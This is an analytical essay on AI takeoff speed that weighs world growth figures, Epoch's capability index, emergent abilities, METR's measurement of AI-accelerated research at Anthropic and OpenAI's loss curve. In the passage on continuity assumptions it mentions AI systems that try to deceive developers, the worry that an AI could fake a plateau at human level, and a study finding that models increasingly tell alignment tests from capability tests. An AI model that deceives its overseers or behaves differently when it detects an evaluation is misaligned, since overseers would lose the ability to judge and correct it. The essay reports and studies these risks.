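Byrnes rejected the procedure. He said his belief in a fast takeoff had no bearing on how much money other kinds of software would make, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. He also thought it had been obvious for decades that AI below human level could earn at least $1 billion a year, since translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry. Starting the range at $1 billion lowers the ratio for Anthropic's $45 billion from 2.6 to 1.7.

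The gradualist replied that Byrnes could not stay neutral. If ordinary AI transforms the world before brain-like AI exists, takeoff has been slow, whatever happens afterwards. Anyone who predicts a fast takeoff is therefore also predicting that earlier AI will fall short of transforming the world, and has to say roughly how far it will get. This seems right, but it also limits how much revenue so far can show. Byrnes could accept AI becoming as important as the internet, and revenue of $45 billion is consistent with expecting a limit between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

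### Growth so far

According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of the 2021 debate, gradualists expected that just before human-level AI arrived, investment would have risen continuously and output would have been growing "at a pretty wild rate" for several years.

World output is not yet growing fast enough to double in four years, which would take growth of about 19% a year. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast world growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, after 3.5% in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The IMF put the average for 2000–19 at 3.7%. On these figures, world output will have grown by about 14% in the four years to the end of 2027.

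War in the Middle East explains little of the shortfall. The IMF estimated that closing the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route, reduced growth in 2026 by about 0.3 points after other supplies made up part of the loss. The forecast for 2027 is weaker evidence than the figures for past years because the IMF did not try to predict a surge caused by AI. According to its *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026), the IMF assumed in its July forecast that the AI boom would moderate and that productivity would get no outside boost. The transcript lists faster adoption of AI as a reason growth might be higher than forecast.

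AI is nevertheless affecting the growth figures. Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, attributes the IMF's slightly improved forecast largely to investment in AI infrastructure. For the United States, estimates of AI's contribution vary widely:

- Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, put it at about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).
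- PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reports an estimate of around a third, which would be about 0.8 points of the 2.3% the IMF expects for 2026.
- In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth in the third quarter of 2026 as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

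The estimates differ partly because American companies buy much of their hardware abroad. National accounts subtract imports, so a chip made in Taiwan and installed in Texas adds nothing to American output. It does add to world output, which Christiano's definition uses. South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, the largest net exporters of AI hardware, beat the IMF's growth forecasts for early 2026 by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell 0.3 points short, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026). South Korea grew at an annual rate of 7.5% that quarter. At that rate, its output would take nearly ten years to double, and the IMF expected growth of only 2.6% for the year as a whole.

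Even if Slok's high figure is correct, it is small compared with the rise in growth needed for world output to double in four years. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so 1.3 points there is about 0.3 points worldwide. World growth is some 16 points below the rate needed.

Building data centres also takes workers and materials from other projects. Baker (2026) notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that American investment in other structures had been falling since the start of 2025, amid widespread reports that businesses could not find construction workers. Computer prices, which used to fall, were rising at an annual rate of 13.1%. This is evidence against Christiano's forecast that Nvidia would lose its markup, but only indirect evidence, because computer prices do not measure one chipmaker's markup.

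Most of this growth comes from building AI rather than using it. Making $10 billion of chips adds to world output even if the models run on them turn out to be useless. Christiano claimed that AI would make the economy far more productive, and the investment boom mainly shows that investors expect gains of this kind. There is still little direct evidence of them, as METR found when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers.

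### Has takeoff started?

People can disagree about whether these growth figures test the old predictions. A disagreement of this kind arose in 2025 under a post by Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research. Shlegeris had called Yudkowsky's comparison of the village idiot and Einstein the most obvious case in which Yudkowsky and his allies had been badly wrong about AI. A critic replied that the essay containing the comparison was about how much room there is above human intelligence, which no recent evidence had addressed. Shlegeris agreed and withdrew the claim. Yudkowsky then said that Shlegeris had understood him correctly the first time, and that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's.

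The critic made a similar objection about takeoff, arguing that the debate had mostly concerned AI much more advanced than anything that existed. Christiano had defined a slow takeoff by doublings of world output. No such doubling had happened, and AI had not noticeably affected world output. By that definition takeoff had not begun, so nobody had had much chance to see whether it would be slow.

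Another participant thought takeoff *had* begun. Before language models, people had pictured takeoff as the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. Instead, programs had appeared that were better than most people at some things and worse at others, and they were already making programmers and mathematicians more productive.

The critic answered that this would make matters worse for Christiano. His argument had been that very powerful AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed, and the world of 2025 was clearly not transformed. If takeoff had already begun, or if powerful AI was only a few years away, it was the kind of takeoff Christiano would call fast. (The critic expected neither.)

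AI's effect on output is now noticeable in the 2026 growth figures, which weakens one part of the critic's case. The rest stands because the effect is still tiny compared with a doubling of output in four years. The two sides were also discussing different claims. The lack of an economic transformation counts against gradual change in the economy, but not against gradual improvement in AI, for which Epoch's index is much better evidence.

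### Too little time for a slow takeoff

Kokotajlo had pointed out the underlying conflict in late 2021. He reasoned that if human-level AI arrived in 2030, Christiano's view implied that world output would double between 2025 and 2028, then double again in 2029 alone. Growth should therefore have been about to speed up, but he saw no sign of it. One could conclude either that powerful AI was further away, which he thought was mostly Christiano and Cotra's conclusion, or that takeoff would be fast, which was mostly his own. He recalled Christiano saying that takeoff would probably be fast if such AI came within ten years.

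Five years later the conflict is sharper because less time is left. The table shows how much world output would have to grow from January 2027 to double in the four years before its first one-year doubling, if that one-year doubling starts at the beginning of a given year. Figures up to 2026 are from the IMF.

| First one-year doubling starts | Four years before it | Growth needed each year from 2027 |
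|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 2024–2027 | 81% |
| January 2029 | 2025–2028 | 37% |
| January 2030 | 2026–2029 | 25% |
| January 2031 | 2027–2030 | 19% |

If growth in 2027 is only the 3.4% that the IMF forecasts, the same rates apply from 2028 and every date in the first column becomes a year later. *AI 2027*'s forecasters now expect takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. If explosive growth followed immediately, the takeoff would almost certainly be fast by Christiano's definition, even if Epoch's index had risen by a steady 14 points a year until then.

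Benchmarks can therefore improve smoothly and powerful AI can arrive soon, while Christiano's economic prediction still fails. How much ordinary growth counts against his prediction depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it is 20 years away, there is plenty of time for a four-year doubling, and he would have predicted 3% growth in 2026. If it is three years away, the same 3% growth is already strong evidence that the economy will have little time to change first.

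Growth could also meet the definition of a slow takeoff too late to matter. Suppose companies build superhuman AI in 2028, but regulation, slow construction and cautious customers delay its use. World output might double between 2029 and 2032 and only then double in a single year. That would count as a slow takeoff, yet superhuman AI would have arrived in an economy much like today's. Kokotajlo thought world output was the wrong measure for this reason. He expected people to lose the ability to change the outcome before growth sped up.

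## Whether any benchmark scale can reveal a jump

One point on Epoch's index may not represent the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. If it doesn't, the index could rise smoothly while ability jumps, or bend while ability rises steadily. Economic growth is easier to interpret because a dollar counts the same wherever it appears in the national accounts, so a doubling of growth has a clear meaning.

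### Ranks and equal steps

The finishing order of a race shows who was faster, but not by how much. Statisticians call such a scale *ordinal*. On an *interval* scale, such as Celsius, equal differences in number also represent equal differences in the quantity measured, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. The zero and unit can be arbitrary. Converting these temperatures to Fahrenheit changes the numbers, but the two increases remain equal.

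Measuring a jump in years of progress requires an interval scale. Suppose a technology scores 10, 20 and 30 in successive years and then 50. The trend predicted 40 and would have reached 50 a year later, so the jump equals one year of progress. Multiplying every score by seven doesn't change this result, because the excess over the trend and the yearly gain grow by the same factor. Squaring the scores also preserves their ranking, but gives 100, 400, 900 and 2,500. The last yearly gain before the jump is then 500, which predicts a score of 1,400, so the jump equals 2.2 years. With square roots, it equals about seven months. The ranking alone isn't enough to determine which of these figures is right.

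### From scores to ability

Epoch AI intends its index to be an interval scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula behind it:

**score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))**

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which is steep if its questions are about equally hard. The *link function* σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

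Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The data can't determine the scale's zero or unit, so they gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, this changes only the numbers on the scale. The link function matters much more, because it determines how much ability each gain in score represents.

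Running the formula backwards gives a model's ability from its score *p*:

**C = D + ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ α**

On the mock AIME, Epoch AI lists scores of 6% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, 47% for o1-mini and 91% for GPT-5. If the benchmark's difficulty is set to 0 and its slope to 1, these scores correspond to abilities of −2.75, −0.12 and 2.31. On this scale, the ability gap between GPT-4o and o1-mini, released five weeks apart, is slightly larger than the gap between o1-mini and GPT-5, released 11 months apart.

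The table repeats the calculation with three other link functions. The units differ from row to row, so only the ratios are comparable.

| Link function | Ability for a score of *p* | GPT-4o to o1-mini | o1-mini to GPT-5 | Ratio of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as in the index | ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Straight line | p | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.9 |
| Quick start, slow finish | −ln(−ln p) | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
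| Slow start, quick finish | ln(−ln(1 − p)) | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The same three scores can therefore make o1-mini's gain look much smaller or much larger than all the progress of the following 11 months. Combining many benchmarks should reduce this uncertainty, since models that score nearly the same on one test may score very differently on another. On the full index, Epoch AI puts the two gaps at 7.6 and 13.4 points, a ratio of 0.6, which is well below the logistic ratio for the mock AIME. o1-mini's advantage was therefore evidently greater in mathematics than elsewhere.

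The benchmark data do little to show which link function is right. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the new model explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the original.

### The case against any vertical axis

Gregory Lewis argued in *General capability*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that no existing measure of AI has steps that each represent the same gain in capability. Lewis compared the index to IQ, whose steps also come from assumptions built into the scoring. Nobody has shown that going from an IQ of 85 to 100 is the same gain in intelligence as going from 130 to 145.

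Better statistics would solve only part of the problem. Even a perfect scale of how well models answer mathematics questions would not necessarily be a scale of mathematical ability. Running speed, for example, has true units, and faster footballers tend to be better, but a footballer who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football.

When Ho and colleagues extended their data back to GPT-3, they found a gain of 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 1.0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although many people had found the earlier gain more impressive. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made progress less noticeable, and that the early data were unreliable. Lewis thought there was less to explain, since the units need not match what impresses people.

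Time horizons have a natural unit, the minute, but treating each minute as an equal step in capability leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was more than twice as long as Claude Opus 4.5's, so that upgrade added more minutes than all earlier progress in AI combined, though it was only 1.3 doublings. Lewis suggested that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. If so, an exponential rise in the horizon might correspond to a steady rise in ability.

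The index and the horizon are in fact close to being the same measure with a different axis. Ho and colleagues found that

**time horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)**

and that this relationship explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Epoch AI reckoned, when it launched the index, that a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling. A straight line on the index therefore appears as an exponential curve on a plot of minutes. Someone who finds one graph reassuring and the other alarming is reacting mostly to the choice of axis.

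Lewis considered economic measures the least bad, because people care about money directly. But a trend can be unsafe to extrapolate even when it is measured in a natural unit like money. One reader replied that if Anthropic's revenue continued on its current trend, it would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

### Benchmarks built around current models

Designers build benchmarks to distinguish between current and upcoming models, which could make progress look smoother than it is. If ability almost stopped rising, designers might make each new benchmark only slightly harder than the last, with a narrower range of difficulty, and models would still climb from low scores to high ones on each test. If ability rose very quickly, designers might make each new benchmark cover a wider range, and scores would still climb at an ordinary pace.

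Epoch's formula can distinguish these cases because it estimates a slope for each benchmark. But it assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and slope. Lewis pointed out that without that assumption, the data determine only a ranking.

He suspected that benchmark design had helped produce the acceleration of 2024. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones, and most tested mathematics, coding or multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. METR's tasks also fall into two kinds. The shortest quarter are mostly single actions that take seconds, while the rest require many correct actions in a row and so separate models more sharply. Scores began to rise faster at about the point where models moved from the first kind to the second. The index and the time horizon might therefore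 agree because both are distorted in a similar way. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark without such a division.

Lewis called this evidence far from conclusive. The formula already allows for steeper slopes, so it may have corrected for the change and measured a real acceleration. Older benchmarks may also have shallow slopes simply because most of the models tested on them scored near the top. His argument is stronger as a warning against treating the two measures as independent. An earlier forum post, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, makes the same point about benchmarks in general. It suggests that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might count as only three separate pieces of evidence.

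Ho and colleagues ruled out some simpler distortions. When they dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the estimated yearly gain usually stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units, close to the original 0.55. Models also scored only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers advertise than on those they don't, a difference that chance could explain. Neither check can detect a bias that nearly all benchmarks share.

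Noise can also make steady progress look like a jump. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method for detecting a doubling in pace raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. On the real data, it found a 1.95-fold acceleration, just under their threshold of two. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study, not to confirm them.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

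Researchers had already argued about whether a choice of metric can create a jump. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, which language models gain suddenly as they get larger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their definition as performance that is no better than chance until a model reaches a certain scale, and much better after that.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these jumps might be a mirage, because many tests gave credit only for an exactly correct answer. If a model's chance of getting each digit of a ten-digit answer right rises from 80% to 90% to 97%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 11% to 35% to 74%. When Schaeffer and colleagues plotted measures that give partial credit, most of the sudden gains became smooth.

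Later studies found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two sets of multiple-choice exams, measuring the probability each model gave to the right answer and the error across all its probabilities. Both measures began to improve only after pretraining loss had fallen below a threshold, as did accuracy. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On an addition task, their results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure of error. The average over many such models could rise smoothly even though each model either had the ability or lacked it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous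 measures.

A jump caused by a strict metric can also matter in practice. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the meaning of a metric matters as well as its mathematical form. An accountant who needs a correct total, for example, gains little from one with nine of its ten digits right.

The dispute limits what a smooth index can show about takeoff. If many abilities appear abruptly but at different times, their average still rises smoothly. A sudden gain in generality might have made many abilities appear together, and the smoothness of Epoch's index is evidence that this did not happen to a large share of the tested abilities. It is only weak evidence about whether any particular ability, including those needed for AI research, appeared gradually.

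### What rescaling cannot change

Stretching or compressing a scale doesn't change the order of the models or the dates they appeared. GPT-4's lead of nearly a year and the time competitors took to match later leaders are therefore the same on any rescaled version of the index. Rankings do depend on the mix of tests. If one model solves 60% of FrontierMath's easier problems and 5% of its hardest, while another solves 40% and 20%, rescaling the scores won't show which is better at mathematics.

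Forecasts are also a fair test when the forecaster fixes the scale in advance. The 2023 result for MATH would have fallen at the same percentile of Steinhardt's forecast if he had first taken the logarithm of every score, because the change would have applied to both the forecast and the result.

Epoch AI's comparison of growth curves only partly meets this condition. Epoch tested the curves on later scores, but it recalculates the index for all models together as new results arrive, so those scores had already helped set the scale. A stricter test would be to freeze the difficulties and slopes of existing benchmarks, publish a forecast, and then score new models on the frozen scale.

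A distorted scale could hide a two-year jump much more easily than a ten-year one. On the index, o1's lead over the best non-reasoning model equaled 1.25 years of progress. For the true jump to be two years, each point of that lead would have to represent 1.6 times as much ability as earlier points. Replacing the logistic curve with either of the lopsided curves in the table changes the ratio of the gaps by about that much, so the index can't rule out a two-year jump.

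A ten-year jump would require the points gained at o1 to be worth eight times as much as earlier points. The distortion would also have to end at o1. If later points were worth eight times as much too, later progress would have been eight times as fast, which is a change in slope rather than a one-time step. Raw scores also make such a jump unlikely, since it should take several tests of different difficulty from near zero to near full marks in one release. Epoch AI lists mock AIME scores of 31% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 73% for o1. On the much harder FrontierMath, the two models scored 2% and 9%.

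The table sorts the main claims about the record by how much they depend on the scale.

| Claim | Effect of rescaling |
|---|---|
| Since 2024, competitors have usually matched a leading model within three or four months | None |
| On several exams, models went from typical expert to best human in a year or two | None |
| Forecasters in 2021 expected too little progress on MATH | None |
| o1 was not a ten-year jump | Could reverse the claim only with an eightfold distortion in one narrow range |
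| o1 was not a two-year jump | Could reverse the claim with a modest distortion |
| The pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024 | Could shrink, enlarge or remove the change |
| Ability is rising in a straight line, or exponentially | Determines the answer |

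## Whether continuity so far predicts continuity near human level

Even if Epoch's index is a fair scale and progress on it was continuous from 2023 to 2026, people still directed the research behind the models released in those years. The most important predictions about takeoff concern what happens once AI can do that research alone. Continuous progress before that point is evidence about progress after it only if the same causes drive both.

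### Why the pattern might carry over

Computing power, data and research effort drive AI progress now, and they will still drive it when AI does most of the research. New chip factories will take years to build whether people or AI design the models. The choice of design may also matter less than one would expect. In one comparison of five language model designs, the worst needed only about six times as much computation as the best to reach a given loss. This is weak evidence that progress will stay continuous, though, because older kinds of network fall much further behind the transformer, and a future design could leave the transformer equally far behind.

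AI is also taking over research piece by piece. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's approved code, and the company reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes* (2026), a page of rough research updates, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this means coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers there can do. METR put the company's overall rate of progress at about twice its earlier level. So an eightfold rise in code came with roughly a twofold rise in progress, which is a large effect but far from an explosion.

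New methods have usually started weak, too. The first reasoning model to set a record, o1-mini, scored within the range that the older trend predicted. Many people think AI will eventually need to learn on the job as people do, something today's models do poorly. Even if that's true, the first models with this ability may learn slowly and forget a lot.

### Why it might not

People who expect a jump once AI can do research autonomously argue that, until then, the speed of human thought limits progress, and the hardware and money behind it grow fairly steadily. An AI that can do research without people could think many times faster than they do and run on all the chips that companies had already bought. One can therefore expect gradual progress up to that point and then a rise from human level to superintelligence within months.

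To see why the last step could matter so much, suppose each experiment takes a researcher ten hours, with nine spent on coding and analysis and one on choosing the experiment and checking the result.

| Hours AI has taken over | Researcher's hours per experiment | Experiments in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 | 2 | 20 |
| 9 | 1 | 40 |
| 10 | 0 | As many as the chips allow |

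Automating the first nine hours raises output tenfold. The gain from automating the tenth depends on how many experiments the chips can run. Output rises by half if they can run only 60 a week, which is too little to call a jump, but a hundredfold if they can run 4,000. The first four rows can't be used to predict which will happen unless the chips are already running short.

A gradualist can answer that AI will take over the tenth hour of work gradually. It will check routine experiments first, then less routine ones, while people go on reviewing the most expensive ones for some time. The remaining disagreement is about how quickly AI will take over the last few tasks and how much computing power each experiment needs.

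### Why single results change few minds

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit thinks that many disagreements about AI safety, including some that have nothing to do with speed, rest on assumptions about continuity. *Continuity Assumptions* (Kulveit, 2022) contrasts a true step with a very steep curve. The two look alike from a distance, but the curve has points partway up. In AI, those points would be systems that are fairly general, or that try to deceive people and do it badly. Developers could then test for deception throughout training and stop when they first saw it. If there is a true step, developers can learn little about strong systems from weak ones, and methods that worked before the step may fail after it.

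A reader objected that a steep enough curve removes the difference, since someone might invent a new learning algorithm that reaches a preschooler's level on its first day of training and superintelligence on its second. Kulveit replied that the developer could still stop on the second day, and might be watching closely because an earlier accident had shown the danger. Another reader pointed out that an AI might fake a plateau at human level until it was far beyond it. That worry has since become more concrete. In November 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds.

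Kulveit doubted that evidence would settle the matter soon. He thought these assumptions come from how people do mathematics and from a lifetime of technical reasoning, so most researchers "won't update much on individual datapoints". He added that clever people can reinterpret a surprising result to fit what they already believed. His example was Christiano and Yudkowsky, who had moved very little towards agreement after years of discussion.

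Some of this stubbornness is reasonable. How far a smooth record should move someone depends on which sudden-gains view they started with.

### A worked example

Take an observer who begins with a 70% chance that progress will stay continuous through human level and a 30% chance that it will not. In odds, that is 7 to 3. Bayes' rule then gives

**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

where the ratio compares how probable a smooth record is on the two assumptions.

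| Likelihood ratio | New odds | Chance of continuity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 to 3 | 70% |
| 2 | 14 to 3 | 82% |
| 10 | 70 to 3 | 96% |

The likelihood ratio in favor of gradualism is about 10 against someone who expected large jumps throughout, if they gave a smooth record from 2023 to 2026 only a 10% chance and gradualists were nearly certain of it. Their view then loses nine-tenths of its weight relative to gradualism. The ratio is 2 against someone who thought a missing idea might turn up in any year and gave even odds that one would have by now. (Greenblatt's estimate from investment was also 2 to 1.) It is 1 against someone who expected a jump only once AI could do research autonomously, because they predicted the same smooth record as the gradualists.

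The value for Yudkowsky's view should be close to 1. In 2021, before any of the results came in, he was predicting business as usual until near the end, so he can't have adopted the view to explain them away. The value should be slightly above 1 because he also thought trends would sometimes break upward before the end.

An observer who is unsure which version of the sudden-gains view is right can divide the 30% among all of them.

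| View | Before | Chance it gave a smooth record | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous throughout | 70% | 100% | 81% |
| Jumps all along | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| A missing idea at any time | 10% | 50% | 6% |
| A jump only at autonomous research | 10% | 100% | 12% |

The chance of some kind of jump falls from 30% to about 19%, but the threshold view becomes slightly more likely, because the evidence counts more heavily against the other two versions. It now accounts for nearly two-thirds of the remaining chance of a jump. More smooth years would eliminate the other two versions and raise the observer's probability of continuity to 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%. That probability can't rise any further before the threshold, however many models arrive on schedule.

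Results from near the threshold can change the likelihood ratio if people who expect a jump say in advance where they think the threshold is. Suppose one of them thinks the jump is equally likely to come when AI does half of all AI research, nine-tenths of it, or all of it. Passing the halfway mark without a jump would rule out one of those three possibilities, giving a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of gradual takeoff. If that person then claimed that only full automation had ever counted, the ratio would return to 1, but this would be cheating because it changes the prediction to fit the result.

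### Faster research at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence from close to the threshold. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal scores, computing and staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR tentatively estimated that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration.

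The size of the speed-up is less certain than its existence. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also warned that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several interpretations. Still, the central estimate was well above what informed people had expected. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

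Researchers also disagree about the shape of the change. Mowshowitz concedes that, on released models alone, one can argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in pace. That view is hard to maintain once unreleased models are included, because they continue to improve faster than the old trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. On that reading, part of the apparent doubling is a one-time jump, which should not be extrapolated.

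A rise of this kind counts against the view that AI would be little help with research until it could do everything. It fits Davidson's model, in which partial automation already speeds up research. It is also consistent with a later jump, because people at Anthropic still decide what to work on and check what the models produce, though they may not do so for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

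### The break in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI's pretraining record, published on 22 November 2026, contains a much sharper bend than any capability index does. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute the number. For each piece of text, take the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results. Reversing the calculation turns a loss back into a typical probability:

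**typical probability of the right next piece = e^(−loss)**

The losses in the table are OpenAI's, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

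Between GPT-4 and the model that did original mathematics, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose only from 40% to 47%. That increase does not indicate what the later model could do that GPT-4 could not, so even a perfectly smooth loss curve would not have shown in advance where the important thresholds lay.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, who calculated the sevenfold acceleration in loss, date the bend to February 2026. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit, so the result does not depend on it. A lead of more than four years over the old trend is a break when measured in years. But several successive models produced that lead, so it is a change of slope rather than a leap by one model.

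It is unclear whether the break would still appear if progress were plotted against something other than time. Kulveit distinguishes continuity over time from continuity over learning effort, and suggests that the jump from AlphaGo to AlphaZero, a later version, is much less pronounced when plotted against effort. The same could be true here. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which the company did not publish. If OpenAI's training runs grew very quickly in 2026, the bend might disappear completely on that plot.

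gw's explanation, that OpenAI fixed its pretraining and then used a backlog of research, would also make the bend less significant. gw points out that Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, described the model behind the first big drop as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Only five or six months then passed before GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three or four months, so ordinary human work could have produced the whole sequence. gw calls this the explanation to beat.

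Anthropic's figures suggest that better methods, as well as more computation, contributed a good deal to its models' improvement. Kaplan responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, describes three unreleased models on the curve, from August, September and November. The November model has a much lower loss and a markedly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2. The report also quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

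The capability indexes show no bend comparable to the one in OpenAI's loss. One reason is that models with similar loss can differ in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR proposed a more specific reason on 5 December, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more text before they answer. A model could therefore be much better at prediction and still gain less than expected on tests that allow long reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

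The bend does little to decide between the main views. Gradualists expect slopes to steepen as AI helps with research, and a catch-up by one company would also fit their view. Davidson's model implies steepening around this time, though he would want to see the inputs. The bend gives little support to the missing-idea view, since Brockman's description suggests that many improvements arrived together. The threshold view implies nothing about 2026 unless its supporters think AI has already crossed the threshold. The bend counts most against people who expected pretraining to level off, and against forecasters who had planned to extend the 2022–2025 line.

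In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that progress in training better predictors is the key to understanding progress in AI. He thinks AI could conceivably set off an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take about five or six months at the new rate, or roughly three or four years at the old one. His forecast partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody predicts which abilities appear at which loss, but "transformative" is so vague that almost any impressive ability could count as success.

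### Current forecasts of an intelligence explosion

In response to METR's findings, Davidson separates the feedback loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because the supply of AI labour grew very quickly over only about two years' worth of progress on the capability index.

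The second link determines the results in the table of experiments above, and Davidson changed his mind about it only slightly. The pace of progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training computation, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. It does not test the more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers could not discover them without bigger training runs. Davidson also changed his mind a little about the third link, because part of the recent gain seems to have come from progress being easier than expected. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should change their mind more about this link, because the acceleration then needs another explanation. Davidson concludes that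 an explosion is "far from inevitable".

Others expect faster progress. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz adds that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Davidson describes himself as less bullish than the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. As recently as February 2026, a simple model that Kwa describes in METR's *Notes* predicted 99% automation of AI research around 2032.

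A forecaster can also take the feedback loop seriously and still expect a long wait. Suppose someone at the start of 2027 gives a 20% chance of full automation by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2040. If full automation has not happened yet, its yearly chance is then about 11% for the first two years and about 4% from then until 2040. This forecaster thinks the feedback loop will either speed up progress soon or turn out to be too weak, leaving progress to depend on slower things. One reason for doubt is that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

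### Observations that would separate the views

Both sides expected a smooth approach to human level, so the useful tests concern the last part of it. The table lists some tests that people could agree on now.

| What to watch | If progress stays continuous | If there is a jump |
|---|---|---|
| A company's pace as AI takes over the last tenth of its research | It rises with each further task | It changes little, then leaps when people are no longer needed |
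| The first scores of a system built on a new method | They stay below the frontier for a year or more | They go from far below the frontier to far above it in one or two versions |
| The source of an unusually large gain | Many improvements, or a matching rise in computation | One idea, with resources unchanged |

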